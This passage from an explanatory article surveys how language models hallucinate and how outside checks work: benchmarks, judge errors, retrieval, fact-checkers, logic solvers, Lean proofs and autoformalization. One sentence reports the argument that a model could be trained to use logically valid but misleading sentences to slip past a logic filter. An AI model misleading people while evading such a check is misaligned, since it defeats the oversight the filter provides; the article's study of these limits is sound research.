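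The drop from 55 to 10 per cent is so large that search probably accounts for most of it, but it doesn't directly measure the effect of search because the two tests use different questions. The memory test contains only questions that five other models had all failed, while the search test leaves out questions that a small Gemini model could answer without searching.

Language models still make mistakes when they are given the right document. In this test, they receive a text of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as summarising a medical study, which they must answer using only that text. The best model failed on about a quarter of the requests. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor here, by more than chance would easily explain, although it had improved by 13 points when answering from memory and by 20 points with search. Better recall therefore does not guarantee that a model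 will use only what a document says. A model that has learned more facts may add more that the document doesn't contain, but these results cannot show whether that happened here.

The leading scores rose only slightly over the next few months. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader in March for answers from memory (78.9 per cent) and with search (85.6 per cent), and GPT-5.2 as the leader for answers from documents (76.2 per cent).

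### Real sources that don't support the claim

A model can cite a real paper and still misreport what it says. Fan and colleagues built their test around this problem. It has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming. Another language model reads each answer and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three rounds. Outside programming, the prompt tells the model to cite a source for every factual claim, and a marking program then looks for two kinds of failure:

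- A reference failure means that the cited source doesn't exist or its details are wrong.
- A content failure means that the source doesn't support the claim.

In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists, but it says the answers to SimpleQA's questions should not change over time.

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest overall rate, 30.2 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent without search. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode fell from 53.8 to 38.2 per cent. The questions about research papers show where search helped:

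```
                              reference failures    content failures
Claude Opus 4.5                     38.6%                83.9%
Claude Opus 4.5 with search          7.0%                29.5%
GPT-5.2                             28.1%                73.8%
GPT-5.2 with search                  6.4%                51.6%
```

With search, both models nearly stopped inventing references, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims still lacked support in the source it cited. The models may have cited papers after seeing only an abstract or a short extract, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. The fault lies as much in the tools as in the models, and developers can fix it.

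The test measures whether the cited source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best system produces incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases, but that figure can include true claims with the wrong citation. If a model wrote that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and cited a paper about radium that never mentions her birth, the claim would count as a hallucination. Models without search have to cite sources from memory, which is much harder than knowing the facts, and this probably explains a good part of their very high hallucination rates.

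The overall figure also combines two measures. For law, medicine and research, it is the share of claims that failed, from a sample of up to five claims per answer in 100 conversations on each subject. For programming, it is the share of whole answers that install, import or call something that doesn't exist. With search, this share fell from 32.2 to 15.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 and rose from 25.7 to 29.0 per cent for Claude, though Claude's rise is small enough to be chance.

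Hallucinations became more common in later rounds of the conversation, except in programming, where the questions tended to become narrower. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later. The model takes the whole conversation as input for each answer, so it processes an invented source from the first round like any other text.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models usually declined to answer when a painting or paper didn't exist, but often guessed when it was real and little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that such items leave some trace in the training data, enough to prompt an answer but not a correct one. This fits the way Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to discuss an invented person but credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he hadn't written.

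Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so 30 per cent is best read as a result for late 2025. It shows that adding a search engine was not enough at the time, but it does not measure how well the newest systems cite their sources.

### Mistakes in the marking

Researchers can't check tens of thousands of answers by hand, so they use language models as judges, but the judges make mistakes and the answer keys contain errors. Work by Haas and colleagues shows how much these errors can affect scores. They removed 145 of 1,218 questions because the sources conflicted or the wording was ambiguous, then allowed a small margin of error for many of the numerical answers. Before that change, the judge had marked a model wrong for giving the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as 2,111,532 instead of 2,111,578. These corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score from 54.0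 to 58.4 with no change to the model.

Errors in a test matter more when models score close to 100 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 3 per cent of the original SimpleQA questions had errors. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, with web search, gets 95.1 per cent right, so those errors could account for more than half of its apparent failures, and the test can no longer measure further improvement.

Judging long answers is harder. For the image test, Cheng and colleagues compared their judge with people who read the answers sentence by sentence. The judge caught 78 per cent of the answers that contained a contradiction, but only 63 per cent of the answers it flagged contained one. It therefore flagged about 23 per cent more answers than actually contained a contradiction (0.783 divided by 0.634 is 1.23). If it behaved similarly on the main test, the models contradicted the facts somewhat less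 often than their scores suggest.

Fan and colleagues' judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0 per cent of references and 87.9 per cent of content. The annotators, who had read the papers, agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent of content. The comparison covered just over 120 claims from ten answers, all about research papers. The judge and the annotators disagreed on about one content verdict in eight, which could change a rate of 30 per cent considerably if most of the disagreements went the same way.

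Google also uses Gemini models to judge a test that Gemini models lead, so the judges may favor their own family. Cheng and colleagues checked this for the memory questions by adding judges from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same. This is good evidence that the judging is fair for short answers, where the judge only has to compare a name or date with the answer key, but weaker evidence that it is fair for long summaries.

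### Errors in use

Tests with prepared questions cannot show how often people run into errors in everyday use. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, came closer. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news, and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of them. But this includes problems such as missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31 per cent of the answers. The more relevant figure here is the 20 per cent of answers that had major problems with accuracy.

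The study used real products and expert readers, and covered 14 languages. But the broadcasters chose the questions, and all of them were about news, where facts change quickly and a model's training data is soon out of date. The 20 per cent figure is therefore an estimate for news questions in mid-2025, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for questions about history or cooking.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, most often citations of cases that don't exist. The database shows that such errors get past lawyers and reach judges, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented cases they caught before filing. The number of entries could rise even as models improve, if more lawyers use them or judges get better at noticing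 the errors.

Published research also contains invented citations. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. That is about 1 per cent of the papers, and a far smaller share of their citations, since most papers have dozens. These shares do not measure how often models invent citations, because many authors will have compiled their references without AI and others will have removed invented ones before submitting.

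## What can be checked outside the model, and what does such a check show?

A reader can catch an invented citation by looking for the cited work, without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Checks of this kind require only the text, not the model's weights. The weakest check is finding a source for a statement, and the strongest is proving the statement by machine, which is possible for far fewer statements.

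### Finding a passage

The usual way to give a chatbot sources is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before the model answers, a separate program searches a collection of documents and adds the most promising passages to the prompt. It typically takes three steps:

1. The program cuts the documents into passages and uses an embedding model to turn each passage into a single vector.
2. It turns the user's question into a vector in the same way.
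3. It picks the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as the question's.

Multiplying two vectors of length 1 number by number and adding up the products gives 1 if they point in the same direction. Here is an invented example:

```

vector           similarity
question   Where was Marie Curie born?       (0.80, 0.60)
passage    Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.   (0.60, 0.80)        0.96
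passage    Irène Curie was born in Paris.    (0.96, 0.28)        0.94
passage    Radium glows in the dark.         (−0.60, 0.80)       0.00
```

The passage about Curie's daughter scores almost as high as the right one, because the two sentences are about similar things. If a different wording moved the question's vector to (1, 0), the right passage would score 0.60 and the wrong one 0.96, so the wrong one would come first. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* also notes that when several items lie close together in the vector space, the search is not guaranteed to return the right one. A query to Wikidata avoids this problem because it matches Curie's identifier exactly.

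A model can be given the right passage and still answer wrongly, because the passage only adds tokens to the prompt. Attention can copy "Warsaw" from it, but softmax still gives every other token some probability, and the associations with Curie stored in the weights still affect the output. This helps explain why models made unsupported claims in the FACTS and HalluHard tests even when they had a document or a search engine.

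The main benefit of retrieval is that it links a statement to a source, which the weights cannot do. A reader can follow the link and check whether the source supports the statement, though the source may itself be wrong.

### Judging claims one at a time

Few readers follow every link, so developers have built programs that do this checking. They split a text into separate claims, look for evidence on each and judge whether the evidence supports it. Checking claims separately shows which part of a sentence needs correcting. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes, both with her husband" contains three claims. The first two are true, but the third is false because she won the second prize alone, after her husband's death.

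Each step can go wrong. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) mention in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a language model may invent claims or produce irrelevant ones when it splits a text. The search for evidence has all the weaknesses of retrieval. The judge is usually another neural network, and its mistakes matter most when the text is mostly right. Suppose an answer contains 18 true claims and 2 false ones, and the judge correctly classifies 90 per cent of each kind. On average, it will flag 1.8 false claims and 1.8 true ones, so half of its warnings will be false alarms.

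Neural fact-checkers have particular trouble with numbers and units. Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested this with 1,500 pairs of sentences, each made up of a sentence from a scientific source and a summary of it. A checker had to label each summary as correct or as having one of four kinds of error: a wrong unit, a wrong order of magnitude, a wrong relation (such as "lower" for "higher") or an unsupported addition. Changing 95 °C to 368.15 K counts as correct, because the temperatures are the same.

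The first column below shows the average F1 score across the five labels. F1 combines the share of a label's items that the checker finds with the share of the checker's uses of that label that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The second column shows how often each checker accepted correct summaries after a program had converted their units.

```

score    conversions accepted
MiniCheck                                    0.295            –
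rules only                                   0.537          48.1%
ModernBERT, trained on this task             0.899          36.5%
ModernBERT, also trained on conversions      0.902          98.2%
DeepSeek V4-Flash                            0.908          83.4%
Claude Opus 4.7                              0.973            –
```

MiniCheck was the best of six ready-made neural fact-checkers, but none of the six correctly labelled a single wrong order of magnitude. Some of the shortfall is probably due to the format of the test, because most such programs only judge whether the evidence supports a claim and don't name the type of error. However, ModernBERT, a small network that Zhang trained on the task itself, rejected nearly two thirds of the converted quantities, mostly because it misclassified them as errors of magnitude.

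The program in the second row has no neural network and converts units exactly, using a table. Zhang used its rules in reverse, to generate new summaries from correct ones by converting the units. The new summaries were therefore also correct, and ModernBERT was trained on them. Other ways of combining the program with ModernBERT did not help. When the program labelled the training examples itself, ModernBERT's score fell to 0.622 with 1,200 examples and to 0.518 with 3,298, because only about half the labels were right.

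The hybrid's rules guarantee that the extra training examples are labelled correctly, but they don't run when it checks a claim. The verdict comes from the network and can be wrong. The test of converted units used the same conversion rules as the training, so the 98.2 per cent shows that the network learned the conversions it was trained on. A separate test on scientific claims is better evidence of a general benefit, and there the score rose only from 0.791 to 0.828.

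### Putting a rule into logic

A program that keeps its rules at checking time can offer more than a probable verdict. Suppose a shop's policy is that customers can return an item if and only if they bought it at most 30 days ago and haven't opened it. As a formula:

> refund ↔ (days ≤ 30 and unopened)

A chatbot tells a customer, "You bought the headphones 12 days ago, so you can return them." To check this, a language model or a person translates the answer into a fact, days = 12, and a conclusion, refund. A solver then looks for values that make a set of formulas true together, or proves that there are none. It runs twice, once with the conclusion assumed false and once with it assumed true:

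```
facts                  can refund be false?   can refund be true?   verdict
12 days                yes, if opened         yes, if unopened      not settled
12 days, unopened      no                     yes                   follows
40 days                yes                    no                    contradicts
```

The chatbot's answer belongs in the first row. The solver also shows that the result depends on a missing fact, whether the customer has opened the box. In the second row, the solver has proved that the refund follows from the policy and the facts. If the customer lied about opening the box, the proof is still valid, but the shop should not have given the refund.

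The result also depends on the translation. Most shops would write something like "You can return unopened items within 30 days", which, read strictly, doesn't cover opened items or later returns. If the translator writes "if" instead of "if and only if", the third row changes to "not settled". Someone has to decide which meaning the shop intended, because the solver can't determine it.

Amazon sells a service of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, and has advertised "up to 99%" verification accuracy. A correct solver makes no mistakes about what follows from its formulas, so errors are most likely to come from translating the text into formulas.

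Chan and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if the translation is perfect. A logically sound conclusion, one that follows validly from true premises, can still mislead people. In their example, a database contains the true statement "Tariffs for France will go up 10%". This implies "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", because "A" implies "A or B". But most readers would take the second statement to mean that tariffs for other countries might rise, and the database contains no evidence for that.

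Conditional sentences can mislead in the same way. The sentence "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up" is true in standard logic if tariffs will rise whatever happens. But people tend to hear "if" as "if and only if", so they would conclude that cutting interest rates would prevent the rise.

Chan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a method in which a language model lists the conclusions that readers are likely to draw from a claim. A logic program then checks each conclusion and lowers the claim's score for any that don't follow. They argue that the language model should not be trained to reason strictly by formal logic, because it needs to predict how people actually reason.

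Their argument shows that a solver's approval is not enough to call a claim trustworthy, but it is not an objection to using a solver to reject answers that contradict a policy. A helpful chatbot would also rarely write sentences like their examples, although they reply that developers or attackers could train a model to use such sentences to get past a logic filter.

### How Lean checks a proof

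In mathematics, people can state the premises completely, as definitions and axioms. A proof assistant is a program for writing such statements and checking proofs of them, and Lean is the one that AI companies use most often. The two rules for addition, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, don't directly say that 0 + n = n, but they are enough to prove it:

```
start    0 + 0 = 0                        first rule
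step     suppose that 0 + n = n
         then 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1   second rule
                          = n + 1         supposition
so       0 + n = n for every n            induction
```

Lean turns a proof like this into an object that lists the rule used at each step and what it is applied to. A fairly small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks that every step has the form its rule requires. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

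Because the kernel checks only the proof, an unreliable author can make a thousand attempts and lose only time on those that fail. Google's AlphaProof worked this way on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to Communications of the ACM, each time Lean rejected a proof, the model had to try again until one passed. The article presents this as an example of Subbarao Kambhampati's approach of pairing a language model with a separate checker, but adds that the approach doesn't suit chatbots well.

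This kind of check does suit software. Proving that a program with a loop is correct usually requires a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true each time it repeats. Invariants are hard to find but much easier to check. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) had language models suggest invariants and a conventional verification tool check them. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, their system solved 431 of 499 problems. For 75 of the problems, simple symbolic methods were enough without a language model. If no suggestion passes within the allowed number of attempts, the system reports "unknown" rather than accepting an incorrect invariant as part of a proof.

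Some trust is still necessary. A bug in the kernel or a fault in the computer could let a bad proof through, although other people can check the same proof with other programs and machines. Readers also need to check that the author has not added a convenient axiom or used "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Software can easily detect both. It is much harder to check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

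### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the results into 372 families. Most results used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

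OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had one. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. OpenAI said that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors, and promised to correct any errors quickly.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs and clarifying the assumptions in some of them. According to Fakti, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been published without full verification.

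Lean's kernel can catch a sign error in a proof, provided that someone has formalized the same argument. The three withdrawals therefore illustrate what a formal proof adds, but they don't indicate how many errors the other manuscripts contain, because specialists will need months to read those.

Formalizing a long proof takes extra work, even for a machine. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours in September to produce its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17 hours.

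A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is new. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results by an early version of GPT-6 Astra, which had formalized every argument in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. That complaint could be justified even if the proofs are correct.

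### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Language models now do most autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. Epoch AI uses Lean to check solutions to a set of 68 mathematical problems. It took 50 of the formal statements from a Google project and had AI write the other 18. They passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. If a statement is wrong, a model could prove something easier than the intended problem and still be credited with solving it.

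Such errors are common in software specifications. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of verified programming tasks whose creators read their own specifications by hand. The creators found that about a tenth were too weak, like the sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, and another sixth were badly translated from the task.

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses two language models to check whether a formal statement matches the original request. The first model is given only the formal statement and describes it in plain English. The second compares this description with the request. Amster and colleagues suspected that a single model given both texts would miss mistakes, because after reading "remove the front element" it would interpret the formal statement the same way. In one example, the formal statement kept everything in a list except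 the last element. The first model described it that way, and the second reported that the request was to remove the first element.

The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a request and a statement in one of four formal languages. People usually build such tests by damaging correct statements, so a judge could score well just by detecting edits. To prevent this, the researchers also rewrote many correct statements without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation. Of the 1,854 correct pairs, 1,029 contained a rewritten statement. Each score below is the average of the percentage of correct pairs accepted and the percentage of incorrect pairs rejected.

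```

Lean   Isabelle   Rocq   Dafny
one model sees both                    79.7     81.5     79.6    84.0
one model sees both, with advice       83.2     85.3     83.0    88.9
claimcheck                             87.9     91.3     88.0    93.1
```

Claimcheck's second model had the same advice, a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors, so the gain over the middle row comes from the two-step design. When the first model could see the request, the tool caught fewer of the incorrect pairs, as the researchers had expected.

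For Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4 per cent of the incorrect statements, whereas the single model with advice rejected 95.9 per cent. Claimcheck still scored higher overall because it wrongly rejected far fewer correct statements, but someone who mainly wants to keep wrong statements out of a library would do better with the single model. The benefit of claimcheck also shrinks as models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 91.4 and 94.8 on its own, and with the advice it came within a point of a version of claimcheck that used Gemini as the judge.

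Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, add checks that don't rely on a language model's opinion. They are formalizing the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the American standards institute NIST. One language model compares each Lean statement directly with the original, and two others do so by translating it back into English. Then come two mechanical checks:

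- The numerical check puts numbers into the statement, where possible, and calculates whether it holds.
- The vacuity check looks for statements that are true for trivial reasons. For example, it replaces the conclusion of a finished proof with an unrelated one and tests whether Lean still accepts the proof.

The vacuity check is needed because any statement, even a false one, can be validly proved from contradictory assumptions. For example, a theorem might assume that Marie Curie was born in only one city and also that she was born in both Warsaw and Paris. A subtler case got past every other method. The library lists an infinite series of points in order of their distance from zero. The Lean version instead ordered them by one coordinate, which is impossible for these points, so its assumptions contradicted each other. The language models classified the translation as faithful, and Lean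 accepted the proof.

The numerical check found another kind of mistake in an existing set of problems, where the Lean statement faithfully translated a false original. In one case, the original implied that a single constant C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for every z between 0 and 1. If z is 0.001, C must be at least 1,000, and the required C grows without limit as z approaches 0. Every language-model judge had accepted the statement.

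They compared the full set of checks with single language models on three sets of statements whose correctness people had already labelled:

```
                          wrong, of those accepted      flagged, of those correct
                          own     Beyond    Proof-      own     Beyond    Proof-
                          set     Comp.     Net         set     Comp.     Net
all checks together       4.8%     1.9%      9.2%      45.1%    38.4%     14.7%
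GPT-5.5 alone            15.7%     4.4%     14.8%      17.6%    11.4%      8.0%
Claude Opus 4.6 alone    31.0%     9.2%     21.4%      12.1%     3.3%      0.6%
```

All the checks together let far fewer wrong statements through, but on the researchers' own set they also flagged nearly half of the correct ones. Some flags on supposedly correct statements were justified, as experts found real defects in 61 statements labelled correct in Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems. The rates also depend on how many wrong statements a set contains. About 61 per cent of the statements in the researchers' own set were wrong, partly because the researchers had added errors on purpose, so its error rate would not apply to a more ordinary collection.

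A formal proof can be finished before anyone has checked that it proves the right statement. In the progress report on the NIST library, 1,142 of the 8,833 numbered equations had a complete Lean proof, but only 641 had passed the checks on their statements. At least 501 of the proofs were therefore valid proofs of statements that nobody had yet confirmed were faithful to the original equations.

Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, distinguishes conformance (whether a program meets a formal statement) from fidelity (whether that statement means what the person asked for). A machine can often decide conformance, but no procedure can decide fidelity because the request is in ordinary language. A single concrete example can still show that the formal statement is wrong. Shashank's system has two language models formalize a request separately, then searches for a case where their versions differ and shows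 it to the person who made the request.

One of the test requests was for an online checkout with seven rules. One rule made shipping free from $50, and another required that adding items never lower the total. These rules conflict, because a $49.99 basket cost $54.98 with shipping and a $50.00 basket cost $50.00. Three language models each identified the conflict, resolved it in a different way, and wrote between 134 and 745 tests. Each model's program passed all of that model's tests but still broke one of the rules. Shashank's system found the two conflicting baskets before any model had written code.

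Across ten such tasks, the models' programs broke 33 rules while passing all of their own tests. Shashank's system wrongly certified three of these violations. All three came from one task, in which both formal versions and all three programs reflected the same reading of an ambiguous phrase. One person designed and ran the study, and the conflicts were planted, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. But the three failures illustrate why a second translator offers little protection if it tends to misread the same sentences as the first.

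### What each check certifies

Suppose a chatbot states that Marie Curie died at the age of 66. Retrieval can find a page that gives this age, which shows that the claim appears in a source. A claim-checking program can then indicate that the page probably supports the chatbot's sentence, but someone has to measure how often the program is wrong.

A solver can go further and prove that she was 66 when she died, given her dates of birth and death (7 November 1867 and 4 July 1934) and a rule for calculating ages. In Lean, one could prove from axioms and definitions that anyone with those two dates died at 66, which is a theorem about the calendar. As with the weekday of her birth, the dates still have to come from a source.
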